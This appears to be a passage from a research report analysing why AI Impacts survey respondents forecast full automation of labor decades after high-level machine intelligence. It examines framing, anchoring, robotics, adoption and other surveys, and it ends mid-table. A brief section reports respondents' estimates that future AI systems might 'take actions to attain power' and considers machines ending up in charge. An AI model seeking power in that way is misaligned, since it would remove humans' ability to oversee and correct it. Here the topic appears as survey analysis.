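HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than workers, and a saving on each task may not add up to a saving on the job. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as an ordered series of steps. A person must check any AI step that stands alone, but several AI steps in a row need only one check at the end. Suppose each step takes a worker 10 minutes, checking takes 12, and the machine's time costs nothing. Giving AI a single step then adds two minutes of work, while giving it three in a row saves 18.

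The order of steps matters as well as their difficulty, but O*NET does not record the order of tasks. Demirer and colleagues took the order from documented business processes and also generated one with a language model. In both datasets, workers were less likely to use AI where the steps suited to it were scattered among other steps.

This helps explain why AI can be good at many tasks and still take over few jobs, but it does not explain a delay after HLMI, when machines can do every step, including the checking. Both survey definitions also require "unaided" machines, which rules out machines that still need a person to check their work.

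Even after HLMI, replacing a worker who does many different tasks could cost more than employing them. Someone in a small clinic may do twenty different things in a day, and twenty specialized machines may each be cheaper only if the clinic keeps them busy. The definition of HLMI allows this because it does not require one machine to do everything or specify how heavily each machine is used. The problem mainly concerns equipment, since software can switch between tasks at little cost, and it seems more likely to delay full automation by years than by decades.

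Learning on the job also links tasks. Demirer and colleagues mention two 2026 studies of how doing one task improves performance at others, one concerning workers and the other machines. An account manager who handles complaints learns which contract terms cause trouble, and then writes better contracts. A machine could do both tasks better than a newcomer but worse than someone with three years' experience of both. "Human workers" naturally includes experienced ones, so HLMI requires machines to outperform them too. A respondent who pictured tasks as isolated tests might have missed this. That oversight could explain a gap of decades between the forecasts only if the respondent also thought learning from long experience was a separate and very hard problem for AI.

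Respondents may also have compared machines with different humans in the two questions. Both questions refer to "human workers" without specifying whether they are average or outstanding, and elsewhere the survey's standards range from a fluent speaker with no training in translation to the best Go players. "Every task" might suggest an ordinary competent person, and "surgeon" a highly trained one. The wording allows this reading, but it hardly supports a long delay between the two milestones, because only trained workers perform surgical tasks.

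### Did respondents follow the logic?

Some answers suggest that respondents were not working out the latest date. Just before the FAOL question, the 2016 questionnaire, in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, asks people to name an occupation "among the final ones to be fully automatable" and forecast when it will be. Occupations cannot all become automatable before the named one does, yet the median forecast for a 50% chance was 100 years for the named occupation and 90 years for all occupations. The sample was small and a few people may have skipped one of the questions, but this inconsistency does not depend on what "task" means.

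Similar reversals appear between groups. In the 2023 forecasts, the 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers are both later than the date for HLMI. A narrow reading of "task" could explain that, but it less easily explains why one of the survey's own tasks, solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, also has a later date than HLMI. The comparison is imperfect, since machines might outperform every mathematician and still not solve a problem that no mathematician has solved.

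Another question in the 2023 survey comes closer to measuring the delay. AI Impacts asked 282 respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would then become "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. FAOL requires machines to be better and cheaper, but not vastly so, so it would presumably come sooner. The gap between two median dates can be longer than the typical delay when forecasts are this spread out, so these answers do not strictly rule out a gap of 50 to 70 years. But they suggest that researchers who start from HLMI and think about professions expect a delay of a few decades at most, even for a much higher standard.

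## Do the order and wording of the questions explain the gap?

Someone who takes "task" narrowly can forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) long after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) without contradicting themselves. But besides different definitions, the two groups in the AI Impacts survey saw different labels, instructions and earlier questions, any of which could have changed their answers.

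The organizers assigned the questions at random, so something respondents read must have caused most of the difference. Random assignment cannot show what it was, because each group got a whole block of questions and the blocks differ in several ways.

Random assignment also cannot show that the gap is a framing effect, since that term applies only if both groups answered about the same event. In the standard example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), people choose between two programs against a disease that threatens 600 lives. One group reads that the safer program will save 200 people, and 72% choose it. Another group reads that 400 people will die under that program, which is the same outcome, and only 22% choose it.

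Adamczewski thinks respondents should in principle give the same forecast for HLMI and FAOL, so he treats them as two framings of one question. One author of a 2025 expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and collect forecasts, is less sure. In a reply to the online critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), this author wrote that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are equivalent, but granted that framing "absolutely could be at play".

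### What each group read

| | HLMI block | FAOL block |
|---|---|---|
| Label | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| Subject | Every task | All occupations |
| Stated assumption | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions earlier in the block | None | Dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then a "final" occupation and its date |
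| Longest horizon in the fixed-years format | 40 years | 50 years |

The different horizons cannot explain much of the gap. It is already wide at 20 years, a horizon both questions used, and it is just as clear in the fixed-probabilities format, which had no horizons.

The labels may matter more. "Intelligence" suggests software solving problems, while "labor" suggests people at work and may bring to mind physical jobs or the politics of employment. Those associations would make FAOL seem further off. A label alone seems unlikely to add fifty years for people who also read the definition, but nobody appears to have tested this by swapping the labels.

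Both the HLMI and FAOL groups got some of the survey's 39 separate tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, so the tasks are not a further difference between them. Grace and colleagues report around 250 estimates for each task, with four tasks per person. If only the 1,714 people in the HLMI group had answered, each task would have had about 176. A difference here could have mattered, because a researcher who had just dated four fairly easy tasks might go on to give an early date for "every task".

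The tasks also cannot have produced the original gap. In the 2016 survey, the HLMI and FAOL questions came near the start and the tasks came much later, according to the supplement by Grace and colleagues, and the gap was already more than 70 years. AI Impacts changed the order of some questions in 2023, so the tasks may have influenced the newer dates.

### A disaster that stops science

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. FAOL respondents could therefore allow for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research, which would push their dates later.

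The possibility of a disruption could account for the gap only if FAOL respondents expected one very soon. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability at ten years was 18% for HLMI and 6% for FAOL. Suppose FAOL respondents would also have given 18% if they had assumed no disruption. To lower that to 6%, they would have needed to think a disruption was about 67% likely within ten years, even if it ruled out full automation completely. If automation could still happen after a disruption, that chance would have to be higher. At 20 years the means were 35% and 12%, which again requires a chance of about two thirds, so nearly all the risk of disruption would have to fall in the first decade.

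People also tend to leave disruptions out of their forecasts unless prompted. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 55. Many FAOL respondents probably assumed normal conditions without being told to. The missing instruction might explain a few years of the gap, but hardly decades.

### The jobs that came first

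In the fixed-probabilities format, FAOL respondents gave fifteen numbers before they reached the FAOL question. The printout of the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) shows that they first read instructions on automatable occupations and gave three dates for each of the four jobs. They then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines can do and gave three dates for that too. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples may have shifted people's overall expectations.

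The best-known mechanism of this kind is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman described the classic experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. The estimates therefore differed by 20 points, about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

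The four jobs would not all have shifted the FAOL date in the same direction. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do the work of truck drivers and retail salespeople within about 12 years, which should have made the FAOL date earlier. The last occupation, which came immediately before FAOL, should have made it later. In 2016 the median for a 50% chance was 100 years for the last occupation and 40 years for HLMI. If people would otherwise have said 40 years for FAOL too, and moved 36% of the way towards 100, they would have said about 62, but the actual median was 90.

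This comparison is very rough, because a wheel of fortune has nothing to do with the United Nations, while the date a respondent has just given for the last occupation is the earliest their FAOL date can be. A careful respondent should therefore move all the way to that date, which would be sound reasoning, not bias.

Neither anchoring nor sound reasoning explains why respondents gave such late dates for the last occupation, since they gave them before reading the words "all occupations". Grace and colleagues broke the 2016 forecasts down by where respondents had studied as undergraduates. The table gives the number of years until a 50% chance.

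| | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 30 | 74 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| FAOL | 104 | 169 |

The Asian and North American groups both put the automation of AI research decades after HLMI, although HLMI covers every task in AI research. This one job accounts for the entire gap in the Asian group's forecasts and for 50 of the 95 years in the North American group's. The samples are small, and the Asian group put FAOL five years before the automation of AI research, which is impossible. Surgeons are a less clear case because the North American group expected machines to overtake them well before HLMI.

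In the 2023 forecasts, both jobs came after HLMI. A chart in the journal paper by Grace and colleagues shows them coming even later than the open mathematics problem, which was the slowest of the 39 tasks at 27 years away.

The survey also presented a large part of an AI researcher's job as a task. A machine would be given a one-sentence research question and would have to run the study and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. Respondents put this 19 years away. Some of the difference from the later date for the whole job is reasonable, since researchers also choose their questions, and a task counted as feasible once a leading lab could build the system within a year, whatever it cost to run. Still, respondents gave AI research a much earlier date as a task than as an occupation, even though they had not yet been asked about FAOL in either case.

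The other rows of the grid could have contributed to the gap. Someone who has just written "10 years" for truck drivers may write a larger number for AI researchers to show how much harder the job is. That might make the dates somewhat later, but the idea of an entire occupation is the more obvious explanation.

### Which dates moved together

The changes between the 2022 and 2023 surveys give another clue. Grace and colleagues ran the same test on single occupations that they ran on HLMI and FAOL.

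| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| HLMI | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |
| Last occupation | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 |
| FAOL | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 |

The dates for AI researchers, the last occupation and FAOL all moved by decades, while the dates for other jobs barely changed. This is what we would expect if people estimate the FAOL date by thinking of the hardest job they can. The pattern is only suggestive, though, because later dates can shift by more years and the wide intervals overlap.

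HLMI forecasts do not seem to depend on hard cases in the same way. The forecast date for routinely proving publishable mathematical theorems, one of the hardest tasks on the list, did not change between the surveys. The 32 tasks in both editions moved one year earlier on average, while HLMI moved more than 12 years earlier. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on the hardest tasks, their forecasts for some of those tasks should have moved too.

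### One guess for everything

HLMI respondents could have looked for the hardest task, but their questions didn't prompt them to. Many may have made a single guess about all tasks together, and psychologists have found two reasons why such a guess might give an early date.

People tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between two bets. In the first, they drew one marble from a bag that was half red and won if it was red. In the second, they drew seven times from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, and won if all seven were red. Most preferred the second bet, although it gave them a 48% chance of winning and the first gave them 50%. Each draw was likely to be red, and they did not lower their estimate enough to account for needing all seven.

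"Every task" is a much longer conjunction than seven marbles. If respondents judged it by how soon machines would manage a typical task, their HLMI forecasts would have been too early. "All occupations" is also a conjunction, but the survey's earlier questions had just prompted FAOL respondents to think about where it was most likely to fail.

The other effect, unpacking, makes a possibility seem more likely when someone spells out its parts. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people what share of deaths in the United States came from natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. In the FAOL block, people unpack the possibility that some job will remain unautomated. Surgery or AI research might, and the respondent has just named a job that probably will. This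 makes full automation by any given year seem less likely.

Both effects would make the FAOL date later than the HLMI date, but they do not show that the FAOL forecast is the mistaken one. Both definitions depend on the last thing that machines learn to do, so either question requires respondents to think about the hardest case. If the earlier questions led FAOL respondents to do this, they corrected a mistake that HLMI respondents went on making, and 2047 is the less reliable date. The questions may also have overcorrected, because people who have just chosen a job for its difficulty are still thinking about why it is hard and may forget how much AI could change in fifty years.

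### How many percentage points is 69 years?

Experiments on wording usually measure their effects in percentage points, and the gap can be measured the same way. In 2110, the average HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve, in Adamczewski's rerun of the analysis, is at 50%. In 2051, the HLMI curve is a little above 50% and the FAOL curve is at 20%. The gap is about 30 percentage points at both dates. This amounts to many years because the curves rise slowly. The average HLMI forecast takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%.

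| Change in the question | Difference in answers |
|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune stops at 65 instead of 10 | 20 points |
| Natural causes of death listed separately | 15 points |
| Fixed probabilities instead of fixed years, for HLMI within 20 years | More than 15 points |
| Tasks instead of occupations, in 2051 or 2110 | About 30 points |

An ordinary wording effect could therefore shift a forecast by decades. Lowering the average HLMI forecast by 15 percentage points at every date would move the year it reaches 50% from 2047 to roughly 2070. Two such effects could explain the whole gap if they added up, but such effects often overlap. The laboratory figures also come from people guessing at facts they didn't know, and AI researchers may be harder to sway on their own subject.

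The effect of the question format is the best evidence that the way a question is asked can sway the forecasts. The format doubled the wait for HLMI, from 17 years to 34. That 17-year difference is only about a quarter of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The two effects are closer as ratios, because asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the wait, which is about the same as doubling it twice.

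The question format also affects forecasts for single occupations. Among people asked when machines could replace retail salespeople, about 85% of those given the fixed-probabilities format expected the chance to reach 50% within 20 years. Among those given the fixed-years format, the median estimate of the chance at 20 years was only 50%.

Other changes of wording in the survey had much smaller effects. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models, and the answers did not detectably change. Grace and colleagues also gave separate groups different versions of a question about human extinction. One group gave a median chance of 5% that future AI advances would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this,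 although that is only one of the ways in which AI could do so. The means were closer, at 16% and 19%. Naming a specific cause raised the estimates, but by far less than 30 percentage points.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in 2023, when it asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* reports that the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

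This is strong evidence that people can give numbers without holding any firm estimate, but it is a poor measure of how far wording could move FAOL forecasts. The two answers are only five percentage points apart, and their ratio is huge because people find very small probabilities hard to express. The institute's survey author made a similar objection in reply to the critique, distinguishing the difficulty of eliciting low probabilities from the effect of a question's wording. That difficulty may help explain the 2016 survey's tiny median chance of FAOL within 20 years, but it has much less bearing on dates for a 50% chance.

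### Two other answers from the survey

Respondents who assumed HLMI exists put the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" at 10% within two years of its arrival and 60% within thirty. The thirty-year median was also 60% in 2022 and was 50% in 2016, so this is one of the survey's steadier results. In a companion question, the median chance that HLMI would make technology improve dramatically faster (e.g. ten times as fast) within thirty years was 80%. It is hard to imagine that, after nearly seventy years, such a world would still have jobs that only people can do well.

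These answers also suggest that using a word for jobs in the question does not by itself push forecasts into the next century. "Professions" means much the same as "occupations", but these respondents had not first estimated dates for particular jobs or tried to identify the last job to be automated. They had also just accepted the premise that HLMI existed, and the longest horizon in the question was thirty years, which may have encouraged them to think of that as a long time.

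But the conflict with the FAOL forecast is smaller than it looks. A smooth curve through the two medians gives a typical delay of about 20 years after HLMI. Combining this curve with the average HLMI forecast, and assuming the two are independent, gives a rough estimate of a 50% chance of vastly superior machines by around 2090. That is over 40 years after the HLMI date, because many possible futures combine a late HLMI with a long delay. FAOL is an easier standard, so it should come before 2090, but the other group of respondents put it in 2116. The answers therefore conflict by at least about 25 years, rather than by the full difference between 20 and 69 years.

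The other check extrapolates from the progress that respondents had seen in their own areas of AI, which avoids the phrases "every task" and "all occupations". For example, if a respondent had seen a fifth of the distance to human-level performance covered in five years, the whole distance would take 25 years at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the forecast for HLMI.

The projection from people's own areas of AI is weaker support for the 2047 HLMI date than the close agreement between the two suggests. Grace and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if most people's areas were heading for human-level performance much earlier or later than AI as a whole, which makes FAOL look like the outlier. But an area of AI, such as speech recognition, is more like a task than a job. The projection could therefore be early for the same reasons as the HLMI date, including a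 failure to consider the work that falls between research areas.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out what causes the gap, researchers would need to vary the definition and the earlier questions independently. In the simplest design, half of the participants would estimate when machines could do "every task", and the other half when they could do "all occupations". Within each half, some participants would answer this question first, and the rest would answer it after giving dates for the four jobs and for an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Everyone would read the same assumption about disruption and the same neutral label, such as "the milestone".

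If the earlier questions cause the gap, people who think about jobs first should also give late dates for "every task", and people who start with "all occupations" should give early dates for it. If the definitions cause the gap, the dates should depend on whether people read "tasks" or "occupations", regardless of which questions came before. If both contribute, each comparison would show a smaller gap. Other groups could see the old labels, or the disruption assumption for only one definition.

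Some participants should also estimate dates for both milestones, in random order, and explain any difference, including what they think machines would still have to learn after HLMI. Participants who give the same date twice presumably regard the milestones as the same event. Only the first answer should count in the comparison between groups, because the first question can affect the second answer: people like to appear consistent, and they may also suspect that two questions call for different answers.

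The experiment could be small. Judging by the spread of the 2023 answers in the fixed-probabilities format, about 45 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between any two groups that is half as large as the gap, with both measured as ratios. Paying 180 participants the $50 each that AI Impacts offered in 2023 would cost $9,000.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment by early December 2026. The anonymized 2023 responses and Adamczewski's analysis code are public and could provide part of the answer. If the survey drew each person's four tasks evenly at random, about half the respondents saw none of the six tasks expected to take more than ten years, and about one in ten saw the open mathematics problem. Comparing the HLMI dates given by people who saw hard tasks with those given by people who saw only easy ones would show whether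 examples change what "every task" brings to mind, provided the tasks came before the HLMI question. Nobody seems to have published that comparison either.

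## Did respondents have robots, adoption or politics in mind?

In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues draw on their experience of testing the questions to suggest two ways respondents may have misread them. People may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Or they may have taken full automation of labor (FAOL) to mean that machines are actually doing the work, although the question told them not to.

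The journal paper of October 2025 omits both suggestions. Grace and colleagues kept the two differences visible in the printed questions, which are the assumption about disruption and the questions about single occupations. They did not explain the cut, and neither version's discussion of the gap includes figures from the testing. The suggested misreadings are therefore informed guesses, but other answers in the survey offer some ways to check them.

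### Physical work

If the label "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) made respondents think only of mental work, they could base their forecasts on progress in software, while people asked about "all occupations" also had to consider jobs with physical work, such as plumbing and nursing. Newer surveys have separated mental from physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's expert panel received a separate round of questions on robotics, and its definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical work.

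AI Impacts did not exclude physical work, and four of its 39 tasks need a body: folding laundry, assembling LEGO, running a 5-kilometer city race on two legs and installing the wiring in a new house. If the survey assigned tasks evenly at random, about 36% of respondents saw at least one of these. If most people otherwise forget about physical work, respondents who saw one of these tasks before the HLMI question should have given later dates. This could be tested with the public data.

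The jobs respondents thought likely to be among the last to become automatable do not fit this explanation well. Computing and the sciences led the list, and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth, with 39 answers. Healthcare, in third place, includes surgeons and nurses, but none of the top five categories is mainly manual work, like construction, repair or farming.

The forecasts for single jobs support the same conclusion. Surgery involves a great deal of manual work and AI research almost none, yet in 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America both expected AI research to be automated about 80 years after surgery. The samples were small, but a difference that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that manual work was the main obstacle.

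### How far behind are robots?

Physical work would also have to lag mental work by about fifty years, and forecasts for robots offer little support for that. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave an even chance of a robot wiring a house within 17 years, seven years sooner than HLMI. The survey counted the task as feasible regardless of cost, so a robot that wires houses more cheaply than electricians could take longer.

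More recent expert views come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average. Participants divided their probability among three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, all of which included robots.

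| Scenario for 2030 | Software | Robots | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days | Do the dishes as fast as people; taxis drive anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Better than every freelance programmer | Assist in any home or factory in the world | 14% | 13% | 18% |

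The economists thus gave a 61% chance to a world with at least moderate progress. This is only a rough guide to what they expected of robots, because participants chose the scenario that fitted best overall, and someone who chose "moderate" may have been thinking mostly about software.

Other forecasts concern robots alone. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that the Norwegian start-up 1X already rents out a household robot for $499 a month, less than half of what a full-time worker earns on the US federal minimum wage. Bank of America expects annual shipments of humanoid robots to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million by 2030. But a robot can sell well without being able to do anyone's job. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster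 quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, still considers humanoids experimental, with limited speed and immature perception and dexterity.

The longer estimates also fall well short of fifty years. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, puts the major breakthroughs in robot hardware about 15 years away. Experts in Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023), *The future(s) of unpaid work*, expected machines to be able to take over 39% of the time spent on a domestic task within ten years. Japanese men among the experts were notably more pessimistic, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues attribute to the unequal division of housework in Japan. Forecasts about physical work may therefore depend partly on how much of it the forecaster does.

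All of these forecasts are about early or partial successes, while FAOL depends on automating the last and hardest manual job. Robots might fold laundry decades before they can repair a burst pipe in a crawl space, so the forecasts don't rule out a long delay.

A stronger objection is that machines able to do all mental work could also do robotics research. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), the key engineering challenges in robotics are designing components, integrating them within a robot's body and developing algorithms for the whole system. Much of that is mental work. The 2023 respondents also thought technology would probably be improving far faster within thirty years of HLMI. If robotics kept its present pace for those thirty years and then went ten times as fast for another twenty, it would make as much progress during a fifty-year delay as in 230 years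 at today's pace.

That figure is probably too high, since factories and physical tests can't speed up as much as thinking can. Even so, the need for robots seems more likely to delay FAOL by ten or twenty years than by fifty. Some respondents may have expected a longer delay without considering that machines would be doing the research by then.

### Machines that nobody uses

The other misreading found in question testing concerns adoption. Regardless of its definition, "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which machines do all the work, and a respondent who skimmed the definition could easily have answered about that world.

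Machines that can do a job may go unused for decades. The survey's definitions already require them to be cheaper than workers, but employers also have to pay to switch. A hospital that has just bought equipment and trained its staff may wait until the equipment wears out. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, also points to rules that protect licensed professionals and a continuing preference for people in certain roles, and expects therapists and judges, among others, to be safe for the immediate future. He expects human checking to remain especially important in law, medicine and finance, where mistakes can have serious consequences. A hospital may prefer that a doctor sign each diagnosis, because someone has to be liable if it is wrong.

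Tawil also describes a strong incentive to automate legal work, because top lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour. High fees will push firms to automate the work around a protected profession, but they may not remove the protection.

The supply of robots could also delay full automation. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that humanoids become able to do most manual tasks within a few years. Demand would be nearly unlimited, but manufacturers would still have to build the robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers. He gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco.

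Even one country that insisted on human judges would delay full adoption, however good the machines were. Respondents were supposed to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, but someone who missed the instruction about adoption could have missed that one too. A respondent thinking of adoption could therefore reasonably give a date in the next century, or "never".

### Capable AI and American jobs

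The Chicago Fed survey shows how slowly experts expect employment to change as AI becomes more capable. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. An ability counted only if an AI system was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Participants then forecast the US labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

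In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, but the median economist still expected labor force participation to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. The median for AI professionals was 54%, so economists' caution about technology alone doesn't explain the small decline. Economists expected a fall to 59.2% even in the slow scenario, because of an aging population and other trends that have little to do with AI. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

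The participation rate can hide some job losses because it includes people who are looking for work. But the economists expected only about 6% of the labor force to be unemployed in 2050 in the rapid scenario, which would leave a little over half of American adults with jobs. They evidently did not think jobs requiring manual skill would be the last to be automated, because they expected skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% of the labor force in 2025 to 8% in 2050, and white-collar jobs to keep their share of about 20%. They expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57%.

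The medians leave out considerable uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario, the combined forecast gave about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050.

Economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion when asked why such capable technology would raise economic growth only modestly. They compared AI with electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. Experts also disagreed about the economy in 2050, mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. These participants clearly treated what AI can do and how many people work as separate questions.

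If respondents had adoption in mind, that could thus explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. On a straight line from 62% in 2026 through 55% in 2050, labor force participation would not reach zero until about 2240. That line isn't a reliable forecast, but it makes 2116 look early for the end of human work.

The Chicago Fed results can't show whether the 2023 respondents had adoption in mind. Most of the Chicago Fed participants were not AI researchers. They had hours to think, and they forecast abilities and employment separately, so they had little reason to confuse the two. The FAOL group had only one question and a four-word instruction. The rapid scenario is also less demanding than FAOL, since it covers "most" tasks and its robots only have to assist.

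The FAOL group's other answers are more informative, and they mostly count against the adoption reading. These respondents expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to become automatable within about 12 years. If they were forecasting adoption, they were predicting that machines would replace every truck driver by around 2035. That would be an odd prediction from people who expected slow adoption to delay full automation for the rest of the century.

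Respondents could have switched to thinking about adoption when the wording changed from "automatable" jobs to "full automation of labor". But in 2016, the median date for the last occupation was already 100 years away in a question that still used "automatable".

The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated do not suggest that they were thinking about adoption either. Someone thinking about law and customers' preferences would probably pick a judge, a priest or a therapist. In O*NET, these jobs belong to the legal and the community and social service categories, and neither category was in the top five. Computing came first, although software companies need no license to replace a programmer and their customers rarely meet one. Concerns about adoption probably pushed some FAOL answers to later dates, but most respondents are unlikely to have had them in mind throughout.

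### A disruption to science

The missing assumption about disruption could explain the gap only if FAOL respondents thought a disruption was about two-thirds likely within ten years, but the probabilities they gave for catastrophe were much lower. In 2023, nearly all respondents estimated the long-run effects of HLMI, assuming it would exist at some point. They gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, a median chance of 5% and a mean chance of 9%.

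Those figures leave out disasters unrelated to AI. Milder disruptions are more likely than extinction, but they would also delay automation less. AI research continued while the Covid-19 pandemic closed universities around the world.

A ban on advanced AI could cause a longer delay, but there is little sign that respondents expected one. When the survey asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, only 5% chose "much slower", though this measures hopes rather than predictions. The gap was also already more than seventy years in 2016, long before the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

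The more basic objection is that few respondents are likely to have read the questions so closely. The FAOL group never saw the HLMI question, so they couldn't have noticed that their own question lacked one of its assumptions. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so most probably didn't have a detailed picture of the coming century in mind.

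Careless reading makes the other two misreadings more plausible, though, because someone who skims a definition tends to rely on what the label suggests.

### Machines in charge

Researchers who think of AI as a tool may also have put FAOL far off because they did not want to accept that it would amount to machines running the world. "All occupations" includes chief executives, generals and heads of government. If machines could do these jobs better and more cheaply, competition would push people to let them, since a company whose human director takes a week over each decision would lose to a rival whose automated director takes a minute.

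Some of the 2023 answers are consistent with this. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, "take actions to attain power". Management, the O*NET category that includes chief executives and legislators, was the fourth most common choice for the last occupation.

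Both facts have simpler explanations. A respondent could expect systems to be able to run a company but doubt that they would try to gain power. Respondents also named management less than a third as often as computing, mathematics and the sciences, and automating those fields would not directly put machines in charge of anyone.

This explanation also has to account for why only the FAOL group resisted. HLMI has the same implication, because "every task" includes every decision a president makes. The word "occupations" might make respondents think of leaders more readily, but none of the four jobs they considered first involves governing.

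Respondents were also willing to consider disturbing possibilities elsewhere in the survey. Of the 2,704 who estimated the long-run effects of HLMI, a number that must include most of the FAOL group, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In another question, 47% said that near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless deserved substantial or extreme concern within the next thirty years, though this may reflect how bad they thought the scenario would be rather than how likely.

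## Do other surveys and forecasts show the same split?

The gap is known only from the AI Impacts surveys, so it could be a quirk of one questionnaire. No other survey appears to have repeated the test by asking one random group about tasks and another about occupations. But several surveys and forecasts have used similar milestones, which differ in how much of the work machines must do, whether the question mentions jobs, and whether physical work counts.

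Three of these surveys predate the launch of ChatGPT. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 responses in 2012 and 2013, using a definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that AI Impacts later made stricter. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, mostly in late 2019.

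The other two sources are from 2026. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Source | What machines must do | Physical work | Compared with | Cost limit | Who answered | 50% date |
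|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | "Most human professions" | Counts | A typical human | None | 170 people, over 40% from AGI groups | 2040 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of the tasks people are paid to do | Counts | A typical human | None | 164 conference attendees | 2043 |
| The same survey | 99% of those tasks | Counts | A typical human | None | The same people | 2068 |
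| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new respondents | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Counts | The median person paid to do the task | None | 289 conference authors | 2060 |
| The same survey, people from 2016 | Every task | Counts | Human workers | Cheaper than people | 49 researchers | 2076 |
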